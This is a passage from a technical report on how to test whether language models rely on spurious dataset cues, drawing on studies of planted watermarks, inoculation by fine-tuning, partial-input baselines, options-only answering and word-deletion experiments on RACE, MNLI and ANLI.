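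Some researchers plant an artificial cue in the training data, which shows that a model can learn that kind of cue. Others weaken a cue already in the data, usually by removing examples until the cue is about equally common with every answer. The source claim needs this second kind of evidence, because even if a model readily learns a planted watermark, its reliance on "not" may come from something other than the training data.

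### Varying how well a cue predicts the answer

Patients with heart disease often have a pacemaker, so a network meant to recognise enlarged hearts on X-rays could detect pacemakers instead. Weng, Pegios and colleagues (2023), in *Fast Diffusion-Based Counterfactuals for Shortcut Removal and Generation*, built three training sets in which 100%, 75% or 50% of the patients with an enlarged heart had a pacemaker. The last set was balanced, so the presence of a pacemaker did not help predict the diagnosis.

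They then used an image generator to remove the pacemaker from test X-rays that showed one and to add one to those that didn't, and measured how far each edit moved the network's confidence in the diagnosis (on a scale from 0 to 1). They did the same for three other cues. The table gives the average size of the change, whether up or down:

| Label | Cue | Trained at 100% | Trained at 75% | Trained at 50% |
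|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarged heart | Pacemaker | 0.36 | 0.15 | 0.12 |
| Collapsed lung | Chest drain | 0.13 | 0.07 | 0.03 |
| Malignant skin lesion | Ruler marks | 0.19 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| Age of a face | Smile | 0.32 | 0.17 | 0.14 |

In all four rows, the change is larger when the cue in training is stronger. This dose-response pattern is more convincing than a comparison of two training sets, because an accidental difference between the sets would be unlikely to produce the same order four times.

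The balanced networks' confidence also changed after the edits, although their training data contained no such cue. Much of this change seems to be a reaction to the editing itself. If a network uses pacemakers as a cue, removing one should lower its confidence and adding one should raise it. In the network trained at 100%, removal lowered confidence by 0.40 on average and addition raised it by 0.26. In the balanced network, both averages were within 0.02 of zero, so the changes on individual X-rays mostly cancelled out. The balanced network for faces became less confident after both edits, by 0.09 when a smile was removed and by 0.04 when one was added, and a preference for smiles could explain only the first fall.

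The direction of the change is therefore more informative than its size. The size hardly differs between the network trained at 75% and the balanced one (0.15 against 0.12). But removing a pacemaker lowered the 75% network's confidence by 0.14 on average, while the balanced network showed no average drop.

The generator may alter signs of the disease along with the pacemaker, a weakness that Weng and colleagues acknowledge and tried to prevent by confining each edit to a small region. The effect of removal was also only about a third as large at 75% as at 100%. A natural cue in exam questions is probably much weaker than either, so we can infer little from perfect planted cues about how much a model would learn from it.

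### Cues that are reliable but rare

A cue can also predict the answer perfectly but rarely occur. In *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification*, Hinns and Martens (2025) trained networks to tell horses from zebras. They put a watermark in a random corner of some zebra pictures and varied the share of zebra pictures that had one. They tested each network on clean pictures and on the same pictures with the watermark added to the zebra pictures.

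Accuracy stayed fairly stable until more than 25% of the training zebras had a watermark. Beyond that point, the accuracy gap between marked and clean pictures grew from 3.6 to 50 percentage points. A network with a 50-point gap had learned only the watermark and classified every clean picture as a horse.

Hinns and Martens also computed importance ratings for the parts of each picture, and these clearly highlighted the watermark once about 15% of the zebras had one. The networks had apparently learned the cue before it affected their accuracy. Such ratings have problems, but they are believable here because the watermark always pointed to the right answer in this test. It could therefore do little to improve the accuracy of a network that already recognised nearly every zebra by its stripes. Watermarked horses would have been a harsher test, because the cue would have misled the network.

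The same could happen with an exam phrase that nearly always marks the correct option but occurs in only 1% of questions. A tester who adds or removes such a phrase should compare the model's scores for options containing it, because accuracy may not change.

### Do the wrong answers match the cue?

Once the cue stops working, a model's wrong answers may show whether it was following the cue. In *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained small language models to evaluate arithmetic expressions, keeping only the last digit of each result. The models wrote out their working and could look back at all of it.

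In one experiment, the model had to raise a number *z* from earlier in the working to the fourth power, then add a second number. In the training items, the second number always made the answer equal to *z*, so a model could get every item right by copying *z*. For example, if *z* is 3, its fourth power is 81, which leaves a remainder of 1, and adding a second number of 2 gives 3 again. In the test items, the second number no longer followed this pattern. If *z* is 3 and the second number is 5, the right answer is 6, but copying still gives 3.

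The model correctly answered 100% of new items that followed the training pattern and 7.0% of those that did not. It answered *z* on 92.7% of the second group, so nearly all its errors were what copying would produce. If its errors on unfamiliar items had been random, about one in nine would have been *z*.

Yang and colleagues planted six cues and tested each on 300 items. When the cue no longer worked, the models still gave the answer it suggested on 69.7% to 99.3% of items. These percentages are of all items, and the percentage of errors that match the cue can be higher. For the cue with the lowest rate, accuracy was 14.7%, so between 64% and 82% of the errors matched the cue, depending on how often the cue happened to give the right answer.

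For one of the six cues, the answer was yes or no, so every wrong answer necessarily matched the cue, and the match adds no information. The model's accuracy of 9.7% is still good evidence that it was following the cue, since guessing would give about 50%.

As a control, a second type of model received each step of the calculation separately and had no access to the cue. It got 86.0% to 99.7% of the same items right, so the items were not simply too hard.

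The injection test on RACE cannot provide evidence of this sort, because each question contains only one suspicious option, and anything else that draws the model to that option would produce the same result as the cue. A tester could fix this by planting two phrases, each equally common in two training sets. In one set, options containing the first phrase would usually be correct, and options containing the second would be correct a quarter of the time. In the other set, the roles would be swapped. A model that learned from the cue would prefer options containing the phrase that usually marked correct answers in its own training set.

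### Weakening a cue that the data already contain

*Detecting Shortcut Learning for Fair Medical AI using Shortcut Testing* (Brown, Tomasev and colleagues, 2022) studied networks that detect fluid around the lungs on chest X-rays. A network can estimate a patient's age from an X-ray, and patients with fluid were slightly older on average (51.3 years against 48.2). Brown and colleagues left out some patients to make a biased training set with an age gap of 11.2 years and a balanced one in which the ages roughly matched. They did not alter any X-ray, so unfamiliar input cannot explain the results.

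Their method, ShorT (for "shortcut testing"), varies how much information about age a network retains. During training, each network also has to predict the patient's age, and the training procedure encourages or discourages this to varying degrees. Brown and colleagues trained 125 networks on each of the three datasets, five at each of 25 settings. They then compared how well age could be predicted from a network's internal numbers with how much its error rates varied by age. If the networks use age as a shortcut, error rates should vary more by age in networks that retain more information about it.

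The measure was a rank correlation, where a negative value means that networks with more information about age had more uneven error rates. The correlation was −0.668 for the biased dataset, −0.224 for the original and 0.116 (not statistically significant) for the balanced one. The apparent use of age thus increased with the age gap in the training data.

A network can retain information without using it. Brown and colleagues compared networks that held about the same amount of information about age, with age estimates off by 8.5 to 9.5 years. Performance differed by 47% per decade of life in the networks trained on biased data and by 1.6% in those trained on balanced data. This gap must therefore come mainly from how the training data linked age to the diagnosis.

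Brown and colleagues use a different definition of "shortcut" because age is a risk factor for many diseases. They count an effect of age as a shortcut if it makes error rates uneven without improving performance much. In this report, age is a cue only to the extent that its link with the disease is specific to the dataset.

Brown and colleagues also tested a network that identifies skin conditions. Patients with acne were on average 18.6 years younger than the others, yet the correlation was only −0.177 and not significant. They conclude that a strong correlation in the data does not always lead to a shortcut. That may be true, but this comparison only weakly supports it. They count −0.224 in the original X-ray data as a shortcut and −0.177 here as no clear shortcut, but with about a hundred networks each, the two values are statistically indistinguishable. This objection does not apply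 to the contrast between the biased and the balanced X-rays, which is much larger.

Weakening one cue can also strengthen a model's use of another. In *When and Why Does Bias Mitigation Work?*, Ravichander, Stacey and Rei (2023) planted two cues in simple tasks and trained BERT models on them. One task was to decide which of two lists had the larger sum over its first five numbers. The first cue was a particular number somewhere in the lists, and the second was a match between numbers at the end of both lists. After ordinary training, the model's answers agreed with the first cue 97.8% of the time and with the second 60.6% of the time, where 50% would mean no influence.

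Ravichander and colleagues then reduced the weight of training examples that contained the first cue. Agreement with that cue fell to 49.9%, but agreement with the second rose to 90.4%. Accuracy on items without the first cue fell slightly, from 83.0% to 80.1%.

Something similar could happen in RACE. If a tester balanced "not" in the training data and the model learned to choose long options instead, its accuracy under attack might not change, even though "not" had been part of the original problem. The tester should therefore measure the model's preference for "not" directly, using options that otherwise match, including in length.

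### Inoculation by fine-tuning

Retraining a model from the start is expensive, and the tester may not know which cue to change. Liu, Schwartz and Smith (2019), in *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning*, propose a cheaper experiment for a model that does well on its original test set but badly on a challenge set. The tester continues the training with a small number of examples from the challenge set, and then tests the model again on the original test set and on new challenge items. Liu and colleagues distinguish three outcomes:

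1. The model improves on the challenge set and stays as good on the original one. The original training data probably lacked variety.
2. Neither score changes. The failure probably reflects a limitation of that type of model.
3. The score on the original test set falls. The two datasets conflict in some way, for instance because the challenge set contains cues of its own.

They applied this to five challenge sets for natural language inference and to Adversarial SQuAD, the dataset of passages with distracting sentences by Jia and Liang. They tried two models on each task, with similar results for both:

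| Challenge set | What it changes | Result of inoculation |
|---|---|---|
| Word overlap | Adds "and true is true" to the hypothesis | Gap closes |
| Negation | Adds "and false is not true" to the hypothesis | Gap closes |
| Spelling errors | Misspells words | Gap remains |
| Length mismatch | Adds "and true is true" five times to the premise | Gap remains |
| Numerical reasoning | Uses new sentence pairs about quantities | Gap closes, but original accuracy falls |
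| Adversarial SQuAD | Adds a distracting sentence to the passage | About 60% of the gap closes, but the original score falls |

For word overlap and negation, 100 examples closed more than 90% of the gap in one model. That is less than 0.03% of the size of its original training set. A model that adapts so quickly could probably already do the task, so inability would be a poor explanation of its failure.

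The result is weaker evidence about the source claim. Negation words are a known cue for "contradiction" in this type of data, and a model that had learned the cue would fail when the tester added "and false is not true". But hardly anyone writes sentences that end like that, so the model might also have failed because the input was unfamiliar. Training on a hundred examples could correct either problem. Liu and colleagues attribute both to the original dataset, which is reasonable for their purpose, but it means that the first outcome can't be used to distinguish a learned cue from a gap in the training data.

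The second outcome is also ambiguous. A model that doesn't improve after a few hundred examples may still improve after many thousands. On length mismatch, one of the models had lost only 2.5% of its accuracy, so it had little to recover.

A more serious weakness is that a model can learn the regularities of the challenge set instead of the skill the set is meant to test. In Adversarial SQuAD, the distracting sentence always comes at the end of the passage. Liu and colleagues suspect that their models exploited this, and they note that Jia and Liang had already seen models learn to ignore the last sentence. Such a model would seem to have overcome the problem, but a distractor at the start of the passage might still lead it to a wrong answer. Ignoring the last sentence would also explain the lower score on ordinary passages, where that sentence sometimes contains the answer.

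The numerical reasoning set has a similar flaw. One of the models closed the whole gap with 100 examples, and it seems unlikely that a model could learn to reason about quantities from so few. Liu and colleagues found that three simple rules get more than 80% of the set right. For example, 35% of the hypotheses contain "more than" or "less than", and 95% of those are labeled "neutral", so guessing "neutral" for them gets about a third of the set right without any arithmetic.

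After the inoculation, a tester can change the form of the challenge by moving the distracting sentence in Adversarial SQuAD, or by using other phrases with "not" in the negation set. If the improvement disappears, the model has learned only to handle that particular test.

### Retraining the RACE models

Lin and colleagues ran a much larger experiment of this kind on RACE. They took the 400 irrelevant options with the highest interference scores and added one of them, chosen at random, to every training question as a fifth option that was always wrong. They then fine-tuned the three base models on these questions, starting again from the pre-trained versions. The table shows accuracy on the RACE test set after ordinary training and after training with the extra options:

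| Model | Unmodified | With "A, B and C" | With the sentence about the movie |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 61.4% → 60.1% | 9.4% → 57.6% | 38.1% → 67.0% |
| ALBERT-base | 68.3% → 68.9% | 21.7% → 68.1% | 33.4% → 74.0% |
| RoBERTa-base | 73.8% → 72.3% | 16.6% → 72.5% | 65.6% → 77.8% |

After retraining, all three models did better when attacked with the sentence about the movie than on the unmodified questions. BERT, for instance, got 67.0% right under attack and 60.1% otherwise. The models had probably learned to discard the sentence, which left them only three options to choose from.

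A rough calculation supports this. BERT gets 39.9% of the unmodified questions wrong. If the attack replaces one of the three wrong options at random, then in a third of these cases, or 13.3% of all questions, it removes the option BERT had picked. BERT then picks the option with the next-highest score. If that is the right one about half the time, accuracy rises by 6.7 percentage points, close to the actual rise of 6.9.

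The right test of the retraining is therefore to compare a model's accuracy with "A, B and C" to its accuracy with the sentence about the movie. A model that discarded the phrase should do about equally well with both. The phrase looks almost harmless when compared with unmodified accuracy, since it lowers BERT's by only 2.5 points and raises RoBERTa's slightly. Compared with the movie sentence, however, it leaves BERT 9.4 points worse, ALBERT 5.9 and RoBERTa 5.3. If both attacks replaced the same options, the models must still choose the phrase over the right answer on roughly 5% to 9% of questions. One possible reason is that similar phrases are sometimes right in the original questions, so the training data gave the models conflicting evidence about them.

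The two attacks probably used options that were among the 400, so the models could have memorised them as wrong. Lin and colleagues therefore looked at the 1,000 options with the highest interference scores. The scores also fell for the 600 not used in training, so the models had learned something more general. But part of that fall may have occurred only because these options were selected for their high scores. A tester could check this by training the same models again without any extra options.

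Lin and colleagues also trained one model with extra options that had high interference scores and another with low-scoring ones, then tested both on 1,186 random options that neither had seen in training. Training with high-scoring options reduced interference more. Low-scoring options would make a model just as familiar with foreign material, so this might suggest that the models had to unlearn something about the wording of the magnets.

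But the training procedure provides another explanation. When a model trains with a fifth option, the pressure to lower that option's score is proportional to

$$p_5 = \frac{e^{s_5}}{e^{s_1}+e^{s_2}+e^{s_3}+e^{s_4}+e^{s_5}}$$

where $s_5$ is the score of the extra option and the others are the scores of the original ones. Suppose the right option scores 3 and the three original wrong ones score 1 each. An extra option that scores 4 has a $p_5$ of 0.66, while one that scores 0 has a $p_5$ of 0.03. The model therefore learns about twenty times as much from the first, whatever the reason for its high score.

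### What the retraining leaves open

The retraining made foreign options familiar and also taught the models that the wording of magnets often goes with a wrong answer. The result is therefore compatible with each of the three invented models described earlier. Model B, which favours all foreign options, and model C, which favours the cue only in foreign options, would both learn to reject foreign options. Model A, which favours the cue everywhere, could learn to reject them too and still prefer "not" among the options written for the passage. All three would then pass the injection test, but model A would go on making the same mistakes on ordinary questions.

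To test the source claim, a tester would have to change how often the cue marks the right answer among the original options, without adding material from outside the dataset. Suppose, for illustration, that 10,000 options in the training set contain "not" and that 3,000 of them, or 30%, are right. Removing 667 questions in which such an option is right would lower the share to the 25% expected by chance, if no other option in those questions contains "not". The tester would train one model without those questions and, for comparison, another without 667 random questions, then repeat both runs several times with different random starting weights.

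If the model had learned its preference from this cue, magnets with "not" should have lower interference scores after the first change than after the second. If the scores were the same after both changes, the preference would more likely come from pre-training, another cue or a reaction to unfamiliar input. Leaving out 1,250 questions instead would lower the share to 20%, making "not" a sign of a wrong answer. If the model then began to avoid options with "not", this would be very hard to explain except by the cue.

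## Does the model use the cue on the ordinary test?

If removing those questions from RACE weakened the model's preference for "not", the model would have learned that preference from the data, but the preference might still add almost nothing to its score. The claim that a model solves a task by shortcuts means that shortcuts produce a good part of its score. To check this, a tester has to estimate how much a cue adds to accuracy on unmodified questions.

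### How much can a cue add to the score?

The tester can start by sorting the ordinary test questions according to where the cue points. The figures in this example are invented:

| Where the cue points | Questions | Accuracy | Right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| To the right answer | 300 | 95% | 285 |
| To a wrong answer | 100 | 65% | 65 |
| Nowhere | 600 | 85% | 510 |
| All questions | 1,000 | 86% | 860 |

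The model would have got many of the 285 right answers in the top row without the cue. The questions with a misleading cue give a tighter limit on how many the cue added. A cue that points to a wrong answer can only do harm, so without it the model would have got at most 35% of those questions wrong. If the questions in the top row are equally hard, the model would also have got at most 35% of them wrong without the cue. The cue can therefore have added at most 105 right answers, or 10.5 percentage points.

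If the questions without the cue are also equally hard, they show how the model does when the cue can't influence it. In that case the cue gains 30 right answers in the top row (95% instead of 85%) and loses 20 where it misleads (65% instead of 85%). The net gain is 10 answers, or 1 point. In symbols,

$$A - A_0 = f_{\text{right}}(A_{\text{right}} - A_0) + f_{\text{wrong}}(A_{\text{wrong}} - A_0)$$

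where $A$ is the overall accuracy, $A_0$ is the accuracy on questions without the cue, and each $f$ is the share of questions in which the cue points to a right or wrong answer.

This model uses the cue, since its accuracy is 30 points higher when the cue is right than when it is wrong. But the cue adds only 1 point to the model's score of 86%. The net gain could even be negative if the cue often led to wrong answers on questions the model would otherwise have got right.

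*Fighting Bias with Bias* (Reif and Schwartz, 2023) reports real figures for MNLI, a language inference dataset like SNLI but with more varied texts. Reif and Schwartz trained a model on the hypotheses alone and set aside the roughly 21% of pairs it found hardest, assuming that cues mislead there. A larger model that saw both sentences got 90.4% of the whole test right and 79.7% of these pairs. By the argument above, at most 20.3% of the remaining pairs were answered correctly only because of cues, which is 16 of the 90.4 percentage points. The true figure is probably lower, because some of the hardest pairs are likely to be hard for other reasons or have a wrong label.

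Reif and Schwartz also removed pairs of this kind from the training data. Accuracy on the misleading test pairs fell to 68.2%, compared with 79.7% when they removed the same number of random pairs. The model now relied more on cues, yet its accuracy on the ordinary test fell only from 90.3% to about 88%.

### Partial-input baselines

To sort questions this way, a tester has to know which cues to look for. A partial-input baseline avoids this by letting a model find them. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, describe the procedure:

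1. Choose which part of each item to keep, such as the hypothesis or the answer options.
2. Remove everything else from the training and test items.
3. Train a new model on the reduced training items.
4. Test it on the reduced test items.

Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023) point out in *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* that hiding the premise from an ordinary model gives results that reflect both its use of cues and its reaction to unfamiliar input. A new model trained on items without the premise doesn't have this problem.

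Hypothesis-only baselines do surprisingly well on language inference. *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (2018) traced this to the habits of the workers who wrote the hypotheses, and its simple classifier got 67% of SNLI right without the premises. Feng and colleagues reached 70.1% with BERT. On MNLI, the best hypothesis-only model of Elazar and colleagues scored 61.7%, compared with 35.4% for always choosing the most common label.

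For RACE, Si, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *What does BERT Learn from Multiple-Choice Reading Comprehension Datasets?*, trained BERT on the options alone. They report results separately for the middle-school and high-school exams:

| Rule or training input | Middle school | High school |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 25.0% | 25.0% |
| Always the longest option | 29.1% | 29.2% |
| Options only | 41.9% | 45.3% |
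| Question and options | 48.1% | 51.5% |
| Passage, question and options | 75.6% | 64.7% |

On the whole test set, the model trained on options alone scored about 44% and the ordinary model about 68%. Length explains little of the options-only model's advantage over guessing, so the options must contain other useful information.

However, Si and colleagues skipped the fourth step of the procedure. They trained the model on items without passages or questions but tested it on complete items, so the test inputs were longer than any it had trained on and contained text it had never learned to use. This probably lowered its score, and a model tested on the options alone might well score above 44%.

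Si and colleagues conclude that BERT mainly learns statistical patterns instead of understanding, but their options-only result doesn't show this. The ordinary model may get some or all of its right answers from the passage, including those it could have guessed from the options. On these figures alone, the cues that the options-only model found might account for anywhere from none to about 44 of the ordinary model's 68 points.

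Subtracting one score from the other doesn't show whether the model uses the cue either. Balepur and Rudinger (2024), in *Is Your Large Language Model Knowledgeable or a Choices-Only Cheater?*, explain that a model that can answer without the question may still use the question when it has it. The difference in scores also doesn't show which items each model gets right. *Adversarial NLI* (2019) introduced ANLI, a dataset built in three rounds by people who tried to write hypotheses that would fool strong models. In the second round, a model trained on complete pairs scored 43.3% and one trained only on hypotheses scored 42.6%, but the two models could have been right about very different pairs.

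### A model that could use cues may not

A better test keeps the part of the item that contains the cue and changes the rest so that the cue points to the wrong answer. *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't* (Srikanth and Rudinger, 2022) does this for premise-hypothesis pairs that a hypothesis-only model or a simple word-counting model had labeled correctly. One hypothesis is "A little girl is riding her ox in a desert." In the original premise, the girl walks the ox in a green field, so the label is "contradiction". In the edited premise, the ox carries her through the Sahara, so the label is "entailment".

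Their RoBERTa model scored 91% on ordinary SNLI with both sentences and 70% with only the hypothesis. They tested the model that saw both sentences on 300 edited SNLI pairs, 50 for each possible change of label:

| Original label | Edited to entailment | Edited to neutral | Edited to contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | – | 76% | 76% |
| Neutral | 42% | – | 78% |
| Contradiction | 90% | 78% | – |

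Average accuracy was 73%, so the model usually followed the new premise rather than the cues in the hypothesis. Srikanth and Rudinger say that accuracy was consistently above 70%, but it was only 42% when the new premise changed a neutral pair to an entailment.

The model got 27% of the edited pairs wrong. If the originals were equally hard, cues can explain the model's correct answers on at most 27% of the pairs that the hypothesis-only model could solve, which is about 19 points of the 91. Some of the errors on edited pairs probably come from the labels rather than the model, because two people labelled these pairs independently and their reported agreement implies that they chose the same label only about 85% of the time.

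Srikanth and Rudinger call partial-input baselines "agnostic warning signs". A high score is a reason to check whether ordinary models ignore the premise, but it doesn't show that they do.

Elazar and colleagues automated the check to run it on more datasets. They took pairs that a model had labelled as entailment or contradiction and replaced each premise with one from another random pair. The two sentences are then usually unrelated, so a model that uses the premise should change its answer. Models trained on the RTE dataset changed their answers in 97% to 100% of cases. Models trained on MNLI did so in only 47% to 82% of cases, so they often kept an answer that the new premise didn't support.

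This result may not show that MNLI models rely on the hypothesis. Workers wrote MNLI hypotheses to go with their premises, so a premise from another pair is unfamiliar in the same way as an option from another passage. When Elazar and colleagues added swapped pairs, labelled "neutral", to one model's training data, the model changed its answer in 99.7% of cases instead of 71.5%, while its ordinary accuracy stayed at 89.3%. The model therefore had not needed to ignore unrelated premises to get its original score. As with the RACE models that Lin and colleagues retrained, the fault was real but easy to remove without lowering ordinary accuracy.

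The swap can also miss a cue. Elazar and colleagues note that a model could pass by checking whether the two sentences share words, since randomly paired sentences rarely do.

### Answering without the question

Large language models can often choose the right option without seeing the question, even without being trained to. Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024), in *Artifacts or Abduction*, gave four models a few solved examples followed by a list of options. In 11 of 12 combinations of model and benchmark, the models did significantly better than always choosing the most common letter. The highest score was 58.5%, on a commonsense benchmark where people wrote the right answers and a language model the wrong ones. A difference in style may have revealed the right answers.

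One possible explanation is that the models had memorized the benchmark. If so, they should pick the correct letter even when the options are blank or all identical, but they rarely beat the baseline in those tests. Another is that they relied on an option prior, such as a tendency to reject options containing "not". In that case, they should do as well when they judge each option alone. They did worse on two of the three benchmarks, so comparing the options must have helped.

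A model can also guess the question from the options. Balepur and colleagues asked one model to write a question for a list of options and then answer it. In 43 cases, it chose the right option and its question had an answer among the options. In 42% of those cases, its question meant the same as the original.

Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025), in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, repeated the test with 12 newer models and read the reasoning some of them wrote. GPT-5 scored 55.7% on a set of school science questions when it saw only the answer options and not the questions. The models sometimes used a clear cue. Given a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle, one model picked the engine because the other three belong in a kitchen. The engine was the right answer to the hidden question, which asked which object could best demonstrate a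 reaction that gives off heat. When the researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove, the model no longer found the right answer.

More often, the models recalled facts, ruled out false statements or reconstructed the question. When a model tried to reconstruct a science question, its version matched the original 83% of the time if it chose the right option and 9% if it did not. A model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached its answer, and Balepur and colleagues treat it only as soft evidence. But if a model rejects "rabbits eat mice" because it is false, it is using knowledge that a science test is meant to measure, which is not a cue by the definition used here. A high options-only score therefore shows that a model can pass a benchmark without seeing the question, but the tester still has to find out whether the model used cues or knowledge.

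Balepur and Rudinger asked whether such guessing affects how models rank. They searched six commonsense datasets for pairs of questions that could share two options but had different answers, such as "the sun" for one question and "the rain" for the other. A model that looks only at the options gives the same answer to both questions and scores 50%. They collected 820 such questions and gave them to 12 language models.

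The models ranked in almost the same order on the new questions as on the originals. With five solved examples in the prompt, the rank correlation was 0.88, which means that about 94% of model pairs kept their order. Balepur and Rudinger conclude that none of these models owed its rank mainly to guessing from the options. That conclusion is fair, but the ranking would also stay the same if every model had gained ten points from cues on the original questions and lost them on the new ones. Comparing accuracy on the two sets can't show whether this happened, because the new questions have only two options and many of the originals have more.

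### Why a low baseline doesn't clear a dataset

A partial-input baseline can also fail on a dataset full of cues. Feng and colleagues demonstrated this by adding one code word to each premise and one to each hypothesis in SNLI. The two words together gave away the label:

| Word in the premise | Hypothesis has B | Hypothesis has D | Hypothesis has F |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction |
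| C | Contradiction | Entailment | Neutral |
| E | Neutral | Contradiction | Entailment |

Each code word occurs with all three labels, so a model that sees only one sentence can't use its code word to predict the label. If the dataset contains only these nine combinations, any partial-input model scores at chance, but a model that sees both words can label every example correctly without understanding any English.

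Feng and colleagues then looked for something similar in real data. They gave the hypothesis-only BERT one extra word, the last noun of the premise. Its accuracy rose from 70.1% to 74.6%, compared with 88.3% for a BERT model given both full sentences. The 4.5-point gain equals 15% of the hypothesis-only model's errors.

One of these pairs has the hypothesis "The young boy is crying" and a premise about a boy smiling at the camera. The model correctly predicted "contradiction" from the word "camera" alone. Its training data included similar pairs, in which a child smiles at a camera and the hypothesis says a child is crying. "Camera" is a cue here because the label would be the same if the boy were smiling at a tree. A hypothesis-only baseline can't find this cue because the cue depends on words from both sentences.

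RACE could also contain cues of this kind. For example, right options might tend to repeat a rare word from the passage. An options-only model can't detect such a pattern, so its 44% accuracy doesn't limit how much an ordinary model gains from all cues combined.

### Deleting words from the input

Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, combined several of these methods to test eight large language models. They deleted classes of words from the test items, such as all nouns, or shuffled the words. Earlier models had kept much of their accuracy on MNLI after such changes, even though people found many of the altered pairs difficult or impossible to label.

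A deletion lowers the score by removing information that the model needs, and may lower it further by pushing the model towards one particular answer. The score may still stay high because the model memorized the item during pre-training or because the remaining words contain cues.

To compare models, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis calculate how much of its above-chance accuracy each one keeps:

$$R = 100 \times \frac{s_{\text{deleted}} - c}{s_{\text{original}} - c}$$

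where $s$ is the accuracy with and without the deletion and $c$ is the chance level. RoBERTa, for instance, scored 87.8% on ordinary MNLI and 72.8% without nouns. Chance is 33.3%, so it kept 39.5 of its 54.5 points above chance, or 72%. The table shows what each model kept without nouns on MNLI and on ANLI:

| Model | MNLI | ANLI |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa (fine-tuned) | 72% | 24% |
| OLMo 3 32B | 70% | 19% |
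| OLMo 3 7B | 68% | 14% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 63% | 29% |
| GPT-4o | 56% | 26% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 49% | 25% |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 47% | 25% |
| Grok 4.7 | 43% | 38% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 36% | 23% |

Every model except Grok 4.7 kept at least 1.5 times as much on MNLI as on ANLI. Grok is the only model that reasoned before answering, but it was tested on only 400 items per task, which is too few to conclude that reasoning explains the difference.

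On inputs without nouns, some models gave nearly the same answer every time. Muse Glimmer chose a single label for 96% of MNLI pairs, compared with 63% of the original pairs. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis corrected for this by recentring, which subtracts each label's average score. DeepSeek kept only 22% of its above-chance performance on MNLI by raw accuracy, but 49% after recentring, so about a third of its apparent loss came from a shift towards one label. Mistral Large 3 and Grok don't provide the scores needed for recentring, so their figures in the table may be too low.

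MNLI is old and widely copied, so the models might have seen it in pre-training. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis looked for signs of memorisation in three ways. They asked Qwen to fill in a missing word, and it succeeded about as often for ANLI as for MNLI. They also measured the probability the models assigned to the least likely words of each item. Finally, they searched a public collection of pre-training text, used for an earlier version of OLMo, for 13-word sequences from the items.

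The search found 72% of the premises from the first round of ANLI but only 21% of those from MNLI. If exposure to the text made models robust, they should have done better on ANLI, but they did worse. Within each dataset, the researchers compared items whose premises appeared in the collection with items whose premises did not. Of 80 comparisons, 7 showed a statistically significant difference, some in each direction, and chance alone would produce about 4. However, the search could find only exact copies, and it did not cover the other models' training text.

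The premises in ANLI's first two rounds come from Wikipedia passages, and removing the nouns may destroy more of the information a reader needs there than in MNLI. The contrast between the two datasets therefore doesn't prove that cues are responsible. A comparison within MNLI is more convincing.

Talman and Chatzikyriakidis trained a simple classifier on the words and word pairs in MNLI hypotheses. They called the 54.3% of premise-hypothesis pairs in the test set that it classified correctly easy, and the rest hard. If cues in the hypothesis keep accuracy up, a model should lose less accuracy on easy pairs than on hard ones when those cues remain. This was true of Qwen and both OLMo models. OLMo 3 32B's accuracy fell 7.5 points less on easy pairs than on hard ones when nouns were removed, and 18.1 points less when the premise was removed.

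When the researchers kept only nouns and verbs, which removes words like "not" and "never", the pattern reversed, and the same three models lost 2.3 to 4.4 points more on easy pairs. The other models didn't show the full pattern on MNLI. GPT-4o, for example, lost 9.2 points more on easy pairs when the nouns were missing.

### How much do cues add when nothing is missing?

These results show what the models use when most of the useful words are gone, but the reliance claim is about unmodified pairs, where a model may not need the cues. On those pairs, OLMo 3 32B got 93.6% of the easy ones and 87.4% of the hard ones right. If easy pairs would be no harder than hard ones without the cues that the classifier found, the model would get at most 12.6% of them wrong. The cues would then add at most about 7 points to its overall accuracy of 91%. The model kept 70% of its above-chance accuracy without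 nouns, but that doesn't mean cues produce anything close to 70% of its ordinary score.

The limit covers only cues that a simple classifier can find in the hypothesis. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis mention word overlap between the two sentences as a cue such a classifier would miss, and a stronger classifier might find more cues in the hypothesis.

### New pairs with and without cues

Their strongest evidence comes from 368 new pairs that none of the models could have seen, because the premises come from Wikipedia text written after 1 September 2026. Two other language models wrote most of the hypotheses. These models followed the MNLI instructions and examples for 168 pairs, and had to avoid well-known cues, such as negation in contradictions, for another 148. The other 52 pairs came from revisions of Wikipedia articles. Volunteers checked every pair.

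The table compares the two styles. The first figure in each cell is for MNLI-style pairs and the second for pairs written without the known cues:

| Model | Accuracy on complete pairs | Kept without nouns | Kept with only nouns and verbs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 100.0% / 97.3% | 72% / 47% | 49% / 71% |
| OLMo 3 32B | 99.4% / 98.0% | 75% / 57% | 50% / 62% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 98.2% / 94.6% | 73% / 54% | 59% / 74% |
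| Muse Glimmer 30B | 98.8% / 98.0% | 54% / 45% | 50% / 68% |
| GPT-4o | 98.2% / 94.6% | 60% / 51% | 56% / 69% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 99.4% / 96.6% | 53% / 49% | 46% / 70% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 98.2% / 93.2% | 52% / 37% | 42% / 68% |
| Grok 4.7 | 98.2% / 93.9% | 50% / 42% | – |

When nouns were removed, all eight models kept more of their performance on the MNLI-style pairs. Memorisation can't explain this, because the pairs were new. But when only nouns and verbs were left, the seven models tested kept more of their performance on the pairs without cues.

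The reversal is weaker evidence than it looks, because a negation can be a cue but is also part of a sentence's meaning. Negation words appeared in 39% of the MNLI-style contradictions and in none of the cue-free ones. Deleting "not" from a contradiction can make it true, so part of the extra loss on MNLI-style pairs may come from lost information. The advantage without nouns is harder to explain this way, since "not" conveys little when the nouns are missing.

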